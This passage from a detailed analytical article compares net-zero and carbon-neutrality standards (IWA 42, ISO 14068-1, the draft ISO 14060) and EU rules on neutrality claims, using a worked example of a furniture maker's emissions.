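| Cut by 2030 | Race to Zero: a fair share of a 50% global cut in carbon dioxide | A fair share of a 50% global cut in all greenhouse gases, from a 2018 base year |
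| Interim targets | SBTi: 5 to 10 years after submission | Every 2 to 5 years |
| Scope 3 | SBTi: at least 67% in near-term targets and 90% in long-term ones | All "relevant" emissions, with reasons for any exclusion |
| Residual emissions | SBTi: at most 10% of covered emissions for most companies | Generally no more than 5% to 10% of the baseline |
| Lobbying | Race to Zero: bring lobbying and trade associations into line with the goal | Take no part in lobbying against climate ambition, directly or indirectly |

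ISO adapted its 2030 goal from UNFCCC's *Minimum Criteria*, the campaign's original rules, which used the phrase "fair share of the 50% global reduction in CO2". ISO kept the fair share and the 50% but widened the goal to all greenhouse gases, which matters to a dairy company whose main problem is methane.

If the furniture maker took the global average as its share, it would cut 100,000 of its 200,000 tonnes by 2030, compared with about 39,800 under SBTi's 2021 criteria. But ISO lets each organization work out its own share and tells it to consider its resources, its past emissions, those of its sector and territory, and the wealth of the places where it operates, and then to report how it arrived at the result. ISO gives no formula for weighing these factors. Race to Zero defined the share no more precisely, but its peer reviewers judged each case by a set of "rules of thumb". ISO adopted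 much of the campaign's language but has no reviewers to interpret it.

On paper, IWA 42 is stricter about residual emissions than most criteria. ISO counts emissions as residual only after "all possible actions", meaning whatever is technically and scientifically feasible, and leaves out the usual economic test. The furniture maker could not call the emissions from its steel residual just because zero-carbon steel is expensive. The 5% to 10% ceiling on residual emissions would allow it 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes. However, this ceiling appears only in a note, and it is hard to reconcile with a table of example sector targets, which ISO aligned with SBTi's standard. The table gives a cut of 72% for forestry, land and agriculture, which leaves 28%, above the ceiling.

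ISO also recommends separate targets for Scopes 1, 2 and 3, though a company with limited Scope 1 emissions may combine the first two. SBTi made separate targets for Scopes 1 and 2 compulsory only in 2026. For purchased electricity, ISO wants companies to base their Scope 2 figure on the average emissions of the local grid whenever possible, and to ensure their purchases lead to new renewable generation. The furniture maker could not then set a target from a Scope 2 figure of zero by buying certificates for all its electricity. Some of the examples are much less careful. ISO's example of a significant cut in energy consumption by 2030 is 80%, which few factories could achieve in eight years.

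Under IWA 42, as under SBTi's criteria, carbon credits do not count towards interim targets, and a company should use only removals to balance its residual emissions. If stored carbon escapes early, the company is no longer net zero until it makes up for the loss.

IWA 42 is less clear about how long the storage must last. A note generally treats storage as low-risk if the gas remains stored for at least 100 years "or within the lifespan" of the gas it balances. A forest that burned down after 120 years would meet the 100-year minimum, although the fossil carbon dioxide it was meant to balance would still be warming the planet. Elsewhere ISO recommends permanent geological storage for fossil carbon dioxide, so a company could cite ISO in support of either standard.

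Under IWA 42, companies should report publicly at least once a year on their progress, each category of Scope 3 emissions, their expected residual emissions and their lobbying. ISO also suggests tying executive pay to interim and long-term targets, and gives 20% of long-term compensation as an example. It recommends independent verification of the data behind a net-zero claim. If verification isn't possible, the company should publish its reasons.

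### Why nobody can certify against it

IWA 42 contains no requirements, which ISO expresses with "shall". It uses "should" for recommendations, "may" for permissions and "can" for possibilities. Verification, as ISO defines it, needs "specified requirements", so a verifier has nothing in IWA 42 to check a company against. If the furniture maker sets no interim targets, it has ignored a recommendation but has not broken a requirement.

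Replacing every "should" with "shall" would not be enough to turn the guidelines into requirements, because the recommendation on Scope 3, for example, appears in three slightly different forms. In one place net-zero targets should include Scope 3 emissions, in another they should do so "as appropriate", and in a third they should include all "relevant" ones, with a justification for any exclusion.

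Suppose the furniture maker's 175,000 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions consist of 120,000 from materials, 30,000 from transport, 15,000 from the disposal of old furniture, 6,000 from commuting and 4,000 from business travel. The company leaves disposal out of its target because customers decide what happens to their sofas. One assessor might accept this. Another might object that the company chose the foam and glue that make the sofas hard to recycle, and nothing in IWA 42 settles which assessor is right.

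A testable version might run as follows:

*The interim target shall cover every Scope 3 category that made up at least 5% of the organization's Scope 3 emissions in the base year. The categories left out shall not exceed 5% in total. The organization shall keep the data and calculations for every category.*

Two assessors with the same data on the furniture maker would reach the same answer. The 5% threshold is 8,750 tonnes. Disposal exceeds it, so the target must include disposal whatever reason the company gives for leaving it out. Commuting and business travel are each below the threshold but total 10,000 tonnes, so the company has to include one of them.

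They might still have different data. Disposal emissions are an estimate, and if the company estimated them at 8,000 tonnes instead of 15,000, it could leave them out. The requirement would need to specify an estimation method and how large an error an assessor may overlook. It would also need a deadline, since a company could otherwise postpone setting its target indefinitely.

Each of these additions has a drawback. The 5% threshold is arbitrary (although SBTi later chose the same figure for its Scope 3 categories), and a company with a troublesome category at 6% will argue for a higher one. A fixed threshold also ignores small categories whose emissions would be easy to cut. The word "relevant" avoids the argument over thresholds because people who disagree about what is relevant can all accept it. This is probably part of why an open workshop could finish in three months.

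BSI acknowledges that IWA 42 is "not a standard on which to provide assurance", but it sells certification to its own scheme, the BSI Net Zero Pathway, which it bases on the guidelines. The certificate can show only that a company meets that scheme's criteria. Another certifier could develop a scheme from the same recommendations and accept exclusions that BSI would reject. BSI also convened the drafting of IWA 42 and hosted the workshop that approved it, so it helped produce the guidelines, runs the scheme and sells the assessment. A similar combination of roles led SBTi to move its validation business into a subsidiary.

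### Reception and use

Nigel Topping, one of the UN's High-Level Climate Champions, welcomed the guidelines at the launch. He told edie that they built on Race to Zero's criteria and could be a core reference text for bringing organizations into line. The Champions oversee Race to Zero, which co-founded the project, so his support is not independent evidence that the guidelines are good.

IEMA, a British professional body for environmental managers, also took part in the workshops but was less positive about the result. It found that the guidance "substantively repeats existing guidance" and agreed that it restates the obvious. IEMA attributed this to the process, in which a wide range of people had to find definitions they could all accept.

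Race to Zero added a criterion on lobbying in June 2022, according to Climate Action's *Race to Zero campaign updates criteria to raise the bar*. ISO later extended the idea to organizations outside the campaign, but only as a recommendation. IEMA therefore gave ISO too much credit when it said IWA 42 had closed one loophole, which let a company announce net-zero ambitions while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against them.

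Tightening its rules lost Race to Zero the support of the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a coalition of financial institutions with $150 trillion in assets, which cut ties with the campaign after the June update. ISO could write demanding guidelines more easily because IWA 42 has no members who could leave and nobody has to follow it.

ISO intended IWA 42 as a common reference, but the guidelines leave open several of the points on which one would be most useful, including what a fair share is, which Scope 3 emissions count and how long a removal has to last. They also repeat existing frameworks, but that is a weaker objection because repetition suits a common reference. In 2024 the Carbon Market Institute, an Australian industry body, praised the guidelines for directing organizations to existing frameworks such as SBTi's instead of adding another.

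Companies can follow IWA 42 without anyone's approval, so there is no register of its users, whereas SBTi can count the companies it has validated. The Carbon Market Institute calls the guidelines "a core reference text", much as ISO described them at the launch, but gives no figures on their use. Before the launch, Our 2050 World hoped to run pilot programmes and to work with governments on their net-zero strategies.

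ISO's catalogue entry, *IWA 42:2022* (2022), offers the full text as a free download, and NBN, the Belgian standards body, also provides the guidelines for free. The draft of their successor costs 67 Swiss francs.

The clearest use of IWA 42 so far is in standard-setting. Besides its role in BSI's certification scheme, it is the starting point for the draft standard ISO 14060. Net Zero Climate's *Guidance on understanding ISO/DIS 14060 and how to contribute to the process* (2026) explains that ISO intends the new standard to make the guidelines verifiable.

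## ISO 14068-1 and the standardization of carbon-neutral claims

In November 2023, a year after IWA 42, ISO published ISO 14068-1, a standard with requirements that a verifier can check a company against. It covers carbon neutrality rather than net zero, and most of its content came from a British specification called PAS 2060.

### From PAS 2060 to an ISO standard

BSI began work on PAS 2060 because the term "carbon neutral" was attracting accusations of greenwash, according to BusinessGreen's *Common standard for carbon neutrality under development*, which names Marks & Spencer and Eurostar among the standard's supporters. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a fast-track document that sponsors develop under BSI's rules to meet an immediate market need (Designing Buildings, *PAS 2060 Specification for the demonstration of carbon neutrality*). BSI announced PAS 2060 in October 2009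 and published it in April 2010.

Taiwan's environment agency sponsored the second edition of PAS 2060, BSI's *Specification for the demonstration of carbon neutrality* (2014). The 13 organizations on its steering group included BP Target Neutral, the oil company's offsetting programme, and the Gold Standard Foundation, which certifies carbon credits. Both had an interest in companies buying credits. A PAS is not a British Standard, and countries did not vote on this one, so its origins were closer to those of SBTi's criteria than to those of an ISO standard.

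PAS 2060 was permissive in places. A company could declare itself carbon neutral in its first period by offsetting alone. After that it had to show a reduction, but reducing emissions per unit of output was enough, so a fast-growing company could emit more each year and still call itself carbon neutral. It could also validate its own declaration, provided it published the evidence.

BSI allows a PAS to become part of the UK's contribution to an international standard, as PAS 2060 did. Ian Byrne, a British carbon consultant, convened the ISO group that wrote ISO 14068-1 and chairs the BSI committee that follows ISO's work in this area. National bodies voted on the final draft, *Greenhouse gas management and climate change management and related activities* (ISO, 2023), between 31 August and 26 October 2023.

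The main changes from PAS 2060 were these:

| Point | PAS 2060 (2014) | ISO 14068-1 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what can be neutral | Almost anything, including towns, families and individuals | Organizations and products, but not territories |
| First claim | Offsets alone are enough | The company must already have cut emissions |
| Order of action | Reductions and offsets, with no clear hierarchy | Reductions and removals in the value chain first, offsets last |
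| Carbon credits | Principles and a list of example schemes | More detailed criteria for credits and for the programmes that issue them |

In BSI's *ISO 14068-1:2023 Climate change management* (2024), a briefing for executives, Byrne calls the requirements "very similar" to those of PAS 2060 and mentions only one slight difference, in the rules on credits. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, lists more differences, including that an organization's first claim can no longer be based entirely on offsets. That change matters more than Byrne's description suggests, since it removed the easiest way to become carbon neutral. Still, UKAS expected to need only about a day and a half to review how each verification body had adapted, so ISO 14068-1 was not a new kind of standard.

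Sources disagree about whether PAS 2060 ended on 1 or 31 December 2025. Keslio's *ISO 14068-1*, a glossary entry by a sustainability consultancy, gives the earlier date and cites BSI. The foreword to BSI's *Climate change management* (2023), the British edition of the ISO standard, gives the later date, which UKAS also set as the deadline for verifiers to migrate. The earlier date probably comes from BSI's other statements that it would withdraw PAS 2060 24 months after publication. BSI published the British edition on 30 November 2023, so the 24 months ended at the start of December 2025. BSI may have marked PAS 2060 as withdrawn in its catalogue then, but 31 December is the better date for practical purposes because verifiers and their accreditor worked to it.

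Claims from before that date did not lapse, because an opinion issued under PAS 2060 remains valid for the historical period it covers (BSI, 2024). A company that called itself carbon neutral in 2022 can still rely on its PAS 2060 opinion for that year, even if the opinion rested on offsets alone.

### What a company has to do

ISO's *Climate change management* (2026), the final draft of a revised edition, changes only the standard's title and number, so its definitions are the same as those in the 2023 edition. Under both, an organization or product is carbon neutral over a given period if its carbon footprint has fallen through emission reductions or extra removals "and, if greater than zero, is then counterbalanced by offsetting".

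Senior management first has to commit to reaching and maintaining carbon neutrality. The company then chooses a subject, which can be the whole organization, part of it or a single product. If it leaves out some of its activities, it has to explain why, so that it can't quietly pick the parts that are easiest to neutralize.

Next, the organization quantifies the footprint, covering all greenhouse gases and, where possible, the whole value chain or life cycle. It may leave out minor sources, and for a product it sells to other businesses, it may stop counting at the factory gate. UKAS reads the standard as requiring ISO's own accounting methods, while Byrne writes that the standard also accepts other protocols. Byrne expects the data on indirect emissions to be the hardest part.

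The company then writes a carbon neutrality management plan, which contains short- and long-term targets, the actions to meet them, the money and staff available, indicators for monitoring progress, and the carbon credits it intends to use.

Under ISO 14068-1, a company must reduce its footprint compared with the baseline before it can claim carbon neutrality. A stated intention to do so is not enough, even in the first reporting period. The company may offset the remainder only after it has made reductions. The credits must represent real, additional, measurable and permanent reductions or removals. "Additional" means that the project would not have happened without the money from credits. The credits also need safeguards against double counting, and the company must retire them in a public registry so that nobody can use them again.

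Finally, the company writes a report and makes its claim, then repeats the process for the next period. The claim applies only to the named subject and period. Keslio warns that a document about one site or product does not cover the whole company.

The standard lets a company offset all the emissions that remain after the cuts it has made so far (its *unabated* emissions), not only its residual emissions. BSI wrongly states on its sales page that the standard restricts offsetting to residual emissions. Under that restriction, a carbon-neutral company would be close to net zero.

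### A neutral company that keeps emitting

The furniture maker from the earlier sections emits 200,000 tonnes a year. Suppose it replaces some of its boilers and switches to a foam supplier with lower emissions, cutting its emissions by 8,000 tonnes, or 4%. It retires 192,000 credits for the rest. If its plan and credits meet the other requirements, it is carbon neutral for that year, although 96% of its emissions continue.

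If it cuts its annual emissions by another 8,000 tonnes every year, it will still emit 120,000 tonnes in the tenth year. Over the ten years, it will have emitted 1.56 million tonnes while being carbon neutral throughout. To reach net zero under IWA 42, it would have to cut its annual emissions to between 10,000 and 20,000 tonnes before using removals for the remainder.

The catalogue entry for ISO's *Climate change management* (2023) states that the standard provides a method and sets no specific emissions thresholds. A verifier could therefore object to a plan whose long-term targets would achieve little, but would have no numerical threshold to cite. The standard has a clause on ambition, but its annex on the subject is only guidance. Byrne also accepts that a company cannot always cut emissions every year and that products in particular may go through periods of little change, as long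 as these fit the longer-term targets.

Whether the company cuts emissions or buys credits also depends on price. If a credit costs $5 and the next available cut, a switch to cleaner steel, costs $100 a tonne, the 192,000 credits would cost $960,000. (Both prices are invented, and credit prices vary a great deal.) Cutting a further 8,000 tonnes would cost $800,000 and save $40,000 in credits. Better insulation pays for itself, which fits Byrne's argument that reductions are often the cheapest way to shrink a footprint because they avoid the need for credits. But the steel costs far more than the credits it would replace, so the company will switch only if its plan commits it to do so or if credits become much more expensive.

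The claim also depends much more on the credits than on the emissions cut at the factory. If one-fifth of the credits represent no real reduction, 38,400 tonnes of emissions are not offset, almost five times what the company cut.

A carbon-neutral claim for a single product costs very little. Suppose the company makes 100,000 chairs of one model a year, each with a footprint of 30 kilograms, for a total of 3,000 tonnes. It cuts this by 5% and buys 2,850 credits for $14,250. It can then call the chair carbon neutral for about 14 cents per chair, regardless of the emissions from its other products.

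### Does the standard make the claim more honest?

Byrne argues that without a standard, many companies claimed carbon neutrality with no evidence, or with nothing except the purchase of a few credits. Under ISO 14068-1, the furniture maker at least has to measure emissions across its value chain, make a real cut and show which credits it retired. Byrne suggests that campaign groups could also use the standard to check whether a company has proper evidence for its claim.

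He also thinks companies need some recognition before they reach net zero, which for most is decades away. In the meantime, their credits can pay for projects in developing countries.

One objection to ISO 14068-1 is that the word "neutral" can mislead customers. Someone who reads that a chair is carbon neutral will probably assume that making it did nothing to warm the planet. The chair in the example still has 95% of its original footprint, yet the company can cite an international standard to support its claim. The standard also can't guarantee that the credits represent real reductions in emissions. A verifier can confirm that a credit came from an eligible programme and that the company retired it, but can only judge whether a forest would have been felled without the project. SBTi's 2024 review of the evidence raised doubts about various types of credit.

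The published title of the 2023 edition, *Climate change management — Transition to net zero — Part 1: Carbon neutrality*, made the problem worse because the standard has no requirements for net zero. The furniture maker, with its 4% cut, could therefore cite a standard with "Transition to net zero" in its title.

Byrne replies that carbon neutrality differs from net zero because it relies on credits. He describes it as a series of steps towards net zero, in which the company's plan should identify when it will eliminate its emissions, and the company should need fewer credits over time. He also warns companies against using credits because they are the easier option, so he does not treat the requirements as enough to prevent this.

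Byrne's distinction between neutrality and net zero is clear enough to readers who see the company's report. A hotel chain choosing between two furniture makers can ask for both reports and find that one has cut its emissions by 4% and the other by 40%. Shoppers see only the label, which is the same on both companies' chairs. PAS 2060 had the same weakness, since it let companies advertise with a shorter, friendlier statement as long as they had published the formal declaration somewhere. Byrne's assurance that consumers can be confident in claims under the ISO standard is therefore too strong. He helped write the standard, and BSI, which published his briefing, has sold verification against it since March 2024.

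A standard could have avoided most of this by requiring a different claim, such as "we cut our emissions by 4% and bought credits for the rest". That would be accurate, but few companies would want to use it in their marketing.

### What the law allows

While ISO was voting on its final draft, the EU was preparing to restrict the claims the draft described. BSI told readers that the EU aimed to ban "climate neutral" claims by 2026 unless organizations could prove them accurate, but the law turned out to be stricter for products.

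The EU adopted the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive (Directive 2024/825) in February 2024 and required member states to apply it from 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to the EU's list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, including claiming, on the basis of offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive impact on the environment in terms of greenhouse gas emissions. A regulator therefore does not have to show that such a claim misled anybody, and a seller cannot defend it by showing that the credits were good. A neutrality claim is acceptable only if it rests on the product's own life-cycle emissions.

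Advertising the furniture maker's chair to EU consumers as carbon neutral could be illegal even if the chair met every requirement of ISO 14068-1. The company could tell them that it had cut the chair's footprint by 5%. It could also advertise its spending on carbon projects, as long as it did not present this spending as reducing the chair's own impact.

The ban covers only claims made to consumers about products. It does not apply to a bid to furnish another company's offices, and a statement that the whole company is carbon neutral falls under the general rules against misleading claims instead. ISO 14068-1 may therefore remain useful in business tenders and corporate reports, where readers are also more likely to look at the evidence.

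The same directive covers promises to consumers about future environmental performance, which would include many net-zero pledges. To make such a promise, a company needs a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert has to verify the plan regularly. The legislature added this verification requirement, which ISO's neutrality principle rules out in ISO standards.

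In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet manufacturer Katjes, which had advertised that it made all its products in a climate-neutral way. Its production still caused emissions, and the company paid for climate projects to offset them. The court held that "climate neutral" can mean either avoiding emissions or offsetting them, and that the advertisement itself must explain which is meant. A reference to a website was not enough. By that reasoning, even a good carbon neutrality report would not have made an unexplained label acceptable.

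BSI's PAS 2060 and its British edition of ISO 14068-1 both state that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations. Conformity can help a company show that its figures are sound if someone challenges them, but it does not give the company the right to use the word "neutral".

### The 2026 revision

ISO's new edition shortens the title to *Climate change management — Carbon neutrality* and changes the number from 14068-1 to 14068. The foreword to the final draft calls it a minor revision and lists only those two changes. The new edition adds no threshold for reductions and doesn't narrow the offsetting rules, so the furniture maker would still qualify.

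The new title is close to the one countries voted on in 2023. That year's final draft was also numbered 14068, and its title also ended in "Carbon neutrality", with no mention of net zero. ISO must have added "Transition to net zero" and the part number after countries approved the draft, between the close of the vote in late October and publication in November.

ISO gives no reason for removing "transition to net zero" from the title of its carbon neutrality standard. The most likely explanation is that it now has a separate draft for net zero, ISO 14060, which does not let companies count credits towards their net-zero targets. ISO (2026) opened the public consultation on that draft on 17 June, six days after voting began on the renamed carbon neutrality standard. It would have been confusing to publish one standard on the transition to net zero that allows offsetting and another that forbids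 it.

The revision moved quickly because it changed little. DIN's *Climate change management*, the German standards body's entry for the project, gives a start date of 8 May 2026, and the final vote ran from 11 June to 6 August. In July, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2023 edition as published and "to be revised". According to Keslio, the new edition was under publication by 20 August and due in September, which implies that it had passed the vote. Keslio advises companies with a certificate or opinion under the 2023 edition to ask the issuing body whether it will remain valid once ISO replaces that edition.

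## ISO 14060, the draft net-zero standard

National bodies have voted on a full draft of ISO 14060, the successor to IWA 42. The draft, ISO's *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), applies to companies, charities, universities and public bodies, but not to products, cities or countries. Banks can use it for their own operations, while a separate standard covers their lending and investing. Any of the draft's rules may still change before publication.

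### Two years of drafting

BSI and ICONTEC, Colombia's national standards body, jointly lead the working group. ISO announced the project in 2024, according to ESG Today's *ISO Releases Draft Net Zero Standard*. Genorma's online catalogue of standards lists 7 October that year as the closing date for comments on a working draft, in its entry *Net Zero Aligned Organizations*.

The working group held 15 international meetings over two years, totaling 41 days. IWA 42 had taken three months. This time, national bodies and liaison organizations appointed the experts, and ISO describes the group as one of the largest in its history. The group wrote two working drafts and a committee draft and dealt with almost 5,000 comments on them, by ISO's count. That count doesn't separate corrections of wording from objections of principle, so it doesn't show how much disagreement there was.

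The ballot ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026. ISS's *Net zero aligned organizations*, the Serbian standards body's entry for the project, lists its stage as "close of voting" on 10 September, a stage reached whether or not the draft is approved. ISO already expects to do more drafting, partly to include results from its work with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol on common accounting rules.

The text also needs editing. Clause 10.2 refers readers to Annex G for methods of dividing a carbon budget among companies, but the table of contents lists those methods under Annex D.

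### Is it a target-setting standard?

ISO introduced the draft as a standard for transition plans, as did BSI's *World's first net zero alignment standard opens for consultation* (2026). An ISO official went further, describing it as "not a target-setting standard". That description is hard to reconcile with clause 10, which requires every organization to set a long-term net-zero target and interim targets. The first interim target can be no more than five years away, and later ones no more than ten years apart. Each of the three scopes needs its own targets, which must cover all relevant greenhouse gases.

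The official has a point, because the clause contains no figure like the 42% cut by 2030 that SBTi's 2021 criteria produced. A company derives its numbers from a net-zero pathway, a quantified trajectory that someone else has worked out for its sector, its country or the world. But the company can't conform without targets, and its transition plan under clause 9 has to show how it will meet them. ISO 14060 is therefore a target-setting standard in any ordinary sense.

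Much therefore depends on which pathways qualify. Under clause 10.2, an independent third party must have developed the pathway, and the pathway must have been through peer review or a similar process. Its assumptions and calculations must be public and free to access. It must suit the company's sector and region, and it can't rely on future technology spreading at a rate that scientists consider highly doubtful. The emissions it allocates to all sectors and countries must add up to a global carbon budget in line with the Paris Agreement. (A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming exceeds a given level.) ISO cites pathways from the IPCC and the International Energy Agency (IEA) as examples.

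If several pathways qualify, the company chooses one and explains why it is more appropriate than the others. This is a weak point because companies using different pathways can together exceed an emissions budget that each pathway meets on its own. Suppose two research groups each divide the same budget of 100 units between steel and cement. One gives steel 60 and cement 40, and the other does the reverse. If steelmakers use the first pathway and cement makers use the second, their plans will total 120 units even though every company conforms to the standard.

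A company with no suitable independent pathway may use one from its own industry association. That pathway must meet the same conditions, including independence, but ISO recommends rather than requires that the company provide extra evidence of independence. If the association has no suitable pathway either, the company can follow the global average.

ISO is firmer about starting dates. Pathways run from 2020. If one starts later, the global budget it is based on must shrink by the world's emissions since 2020, so a late start doesn't reset it.

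### Net zero after 2050

Race to Zero and IWA 42 both set 2050 as the latest date for reaching net zero. Under the draft, an organization may use its country's target date if that is later, such as 2070 in India. If the country has no target, the date depends on its World Bank income category, according to ISO's consultation guide.

Suppose a factory emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and has to cut its annual emissions in a straight line to a residual level of 10,000 tonnes. If it reaches that level in 2050, it emits 1.85 million tonnes between 2020 and 2070, including 20 years at the residual level. If it reaches that level in 2070, it emits 2.75 million tonnes over the same period, almost 50% more.

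The working group justified the later dates by the principle of equity and justice, which accounts for countries' different economic and technical capacities. There is also a practical argument for them, since a 2050 deadline would require an Indian manufacturer to reach net zero 20 years before the government that plans its electricity supply. The manufacturer might well ignore the standard instead. Such a rule would also have been hard to pass in a ballot where India has the same vote as Germany.

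New companies outside high-income countries get a smaller concession. They may set their first interim target for emissions per unit of product instead of total emissions, so their total can rise for a few years as they grow.

### A budget for Scope 1

Most net-zero criteria specify an emissions level for a given year. For Scope 1, clause 10.4 also limits the total a company may emit between its base year and its net-zero year. The working group chose this approach because cumulative emissions determine how far the temperature rises.

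Take a company that emitted 100 kilotonnes (kt) in 2020 and whose pathway falls in a straight line to 10 kt in 2050. Its average over the 30 years is 55 kt, so its budget is 1,650 kt. If the company makes no cuts before 2030, it can still reach 10 kt by 2050, but it will have overspent:

| Scope 1 emissions, in kt | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2050 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 2020 to 2050 | 850 | 550 | 250 | 1,650 |
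| Flat to 2030, then a straight line to 2050 | 1,000 | 775 | 325 | 2,100 |
| Flat to 2030, then a straight line to 2040 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 | 1,650 |

To stay within its budget after the late start, the company has to cut 9 kt a year instead of the original 3 and reach 10 kt by 2040, ten years early. If it waits until 2035, it will have used 1,500 kt, and the remaining 150 kt will last 15 years only if it immediately cuts its emissions by 90%, to 10 kt a year.

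A rule that set only the end point would allow the second row's 450 kt of extra emissions. SBTi's Version 2.0 requires faster cuts after a missed target but doesn't require the company to make up for the excess. For Scope 1, ISO's draft is clearly stricter.

The budget covers most of a cement works' emissions, because most of them are Scope 1. It covers only 5% of the furniture maker's, since its boilers and vans produce 10,000 of its 200,000 tonnes. The working group's reason for a budget applies equally to the other 95%, because a tonne of emissions causes the same warming in any scope. But a company can measure its own boilers' emissions accurately, while its figures for a supplier's steel may change whenever the data improve, which would make a fixed budget difficult to enforce. The steel mill's emissions come under a budget if the mill adopts the standard too.

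### 1.5°C in the principles, 1.6°C in the budget

Clause 4.2 sets out a principle of urgency, under which organizations help to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century "with low or no overshoot". A note to clause 10.4 describes pathways based on a global budget of 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. ISO calculates that this budget gives an even chance of keeping peak warming to about 1.6°C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes. The difference of 100 billion tonnes is about two and a half years of global emissions at recent rates.

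The larger budget seems to follow from the later dates. The note mentions extra room for organizations in emerging economies whose national targets fall after 2050, and no other sector or country gives up an equal amount to offset it.

The two temperatures are just barely compatible. Climate scientists generally count a peak of 1.6°C as limited overshoot if the temperature returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That requires the world to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. The draft only requires companies to stay at net zero once they get there, and going below zero is optional. If every organization followed these pathways, warming would therefore probably stay near its peak unless somebody else paid for the extra removals.

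A verifier will probably not raise the matter, because the binding requirement in clause 10.2 is a pathway consistent with the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. In that agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C, and 1.6°C fits that wording. The principles are less binding, since a company making a claim only has to take them into account. But a company that cited ISO 14060 as proof that its targets were aligned with 1.5°C would be claiming more than this budget supports.

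### Electricity and the value chain

For Scope 2, a company's long-term target must use location-based accounting, which counts the average emissions of the grids that supply the company. Its interim targets are for the share of low-carbon energy it uses, and contracts and certificates count toward them. The furniture maker could meet a 2030 target by buying certificates for all its electricity, but the certificates would not count toward its 2050 target, which depends on the grid becoming clean. ISO defines low-carbon energy, which includes nuclear power, as energy that causes less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle.

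The draft requires the long-term target to cover all Scope 3 emissions, whereas SBTi's Version 2.0 makes long-term Scope 3 targets optional. Interim targets need to cover only "significant" emissions. IWA 42 had recommended covering "relevant" emissions and left users to interpret the term, which Clause 10.6.2 of the draft replaces with a test.

The company first rates each source by its magnitude and by how much influence the company has over it. Sources that are high on both must be in the target, and sources that are low on both are optional. A source that is high on only one must be in the target if it also meets a secondary criterion, such as exposing the company to climate-related risk, appearing in guidance for the sector, resulting from outsourced work or coming from employees' travel.

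The company sets its own thresholds but has to explain them. The furniture maker's materials and transport are large sources and come from suppliers under contract, so the target includes them. The disposal of old furniture makes up 8.6% of its Scope 3 emissions. If the company sets its magnitude threshold at 10%, disposal counts as small, and the company can leave it out because it has little influence over what households do with old furniture. If the threshold is 5%, disposal counts as large and goes into the target as soon as one secondary criterion applies. Business travel is small, but the target may include it even when disposal is left out, because the company decides who flies and employees' travel is a secondary criterion.

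This is more testable than IWA 42, because assessors can check whether the company applied its own thresholds correctly. They still can't tell it that a 10% threshold is too high. Two similar furniture makers could therefore set targets with different coverage, which a fixed threshold such as SBTi's 5% would avoid. However, the company has to publish the share of Scope 3 it has left out and its reasons. For any excluded source that is high on one of the two main criteria, it must also plan action and set an activity target, which covers what the company does rather than what it emits.

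The test could be quite demanding for a maker of gas boilers. Emissions from boilers in use are large by any threshold, and the company could hardly deny that they expose it to risk when governments are restricting gas heating. It would have to include them in its interim targets, whereas SBTi's standard lets it ask to leave them out.

Clause 10.7 requires every organization to set activity targets for improving its energy efficiency and for moving away from using, supporting and investing in fossil fuels. Organizations that use land must also ensure that their own operations cause no deforestation. The clause doesn't set a pace for the move away from fossil fuels, so an oil company could open a new field and still have such a target. The UN High-Level Expert Group would not have allowed that company to make any net-zero claim.

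Small companies have to meet the same requirements as multinationals. Annex A suggests simpler methods for them, such as counting only their largest Scope 3 categories, but ISO explains that following the annex is no basis for claiming conformity.

### Residual emissions, removals and credits

IWA 42 left economic feasibility out of its definition of residual emissions, and ISO 14060 brings it back. The initial estimate of these emissions comes from the company's pathway. If the company later expects its residual emissions to exceed what the pathway allows, clause 10.3 requires it to do a feasibility analysis and publish the result.

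In the analysis, the company surveys the technical solutions available at scale and compares their costs and benefits with the cost of removing the same emissions from the atmosphere. It may also argue that it can't afford further cuts, for example by showing that it is making a loss. The comparison with removals could discourage deep cuts, because the cheaper removals are, the more emissions a company can describe as infeasible to cut. If cleaner steel costs the furniture maker $100 per tonne of emissions avoided, and a forestry project will remove a tonne for $30 (both prices are invented), the analysis favours keeping the old steel.

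Clause 12.4 of ISO 14060 requires carbon storage with an expected life of at least 100 years, so forestry can qualify. IWA 42 had supported both that minimum and permanent geological storage for fossil carbon dioxide. The draft adopts the weaker requirement and also allows shorter-lived storage if insurance or a reserve of spare credits covers the shortfall. Companies must consider increasing the share of longer-lasting removals over time, but they don't have to increase it.

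A company needs its first removal milestone within five years of setting its targets, so that it doesn't find itself unable to buy enough removals in 2049. The milestone can be modest. One of ISO's examples is a feasibility study with pilot tests.

Carbon credits never count as progress towards an emissions target, but Clause 5.4 permits them for other purposes. Removal credits can balance residual emissions at net zero and help a company reach its removal milestones before then. Credits of any type can serve as a contribution to the global effort, as compensation for historical emissions and, in some circumstances, as part of the remedy for a missed target. A note also suggests becoming carbon neutral under ISO 14068-1 on the way to net zero. The furniture maker could then buy its 192,000 credits and call itself carbon neutral under ISO 14068-1 while pursuing a net-zero target under ISO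 14060, but the credits would not bring it closer to that target.

The draft has similar rules for certificates for low-carbon goods, such as steel from a clean mill that the company doesn't buy from. A company may buy them for emissions it can't trace or influence, but must report them separately. The draft doesn't let the company use them in place of the reductions in its plan, although SBTi's Version 2.0 does.

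Clause 11.3 also requires companies to spend money on climate action and disclose the amount relative to their remaining emissions, but it sets no minimum. The furniture maker could set aside $1,000 for its 200,000 tonnes and report that it pays half a cent per tonne. Only pressure from the report's readers would push it to pay more. SBTi's recognition programme sets fixed prices, but participation is voluntary. The ISO draft also requires companies that take part in public debate on climate policy to work to align their lobbying, including through trade associations, with the Paris Agreement. IWA 42 only recommended this.

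### Four claims

Clause 16 divides the road to net zero into four stages and prescribes wording for each:

| Stage | Core of the claim | What the company needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspiration | "commits to set a net zero target" | No earlier net-zero or carbon-neutral target | 2 years, or 3 with an extension |
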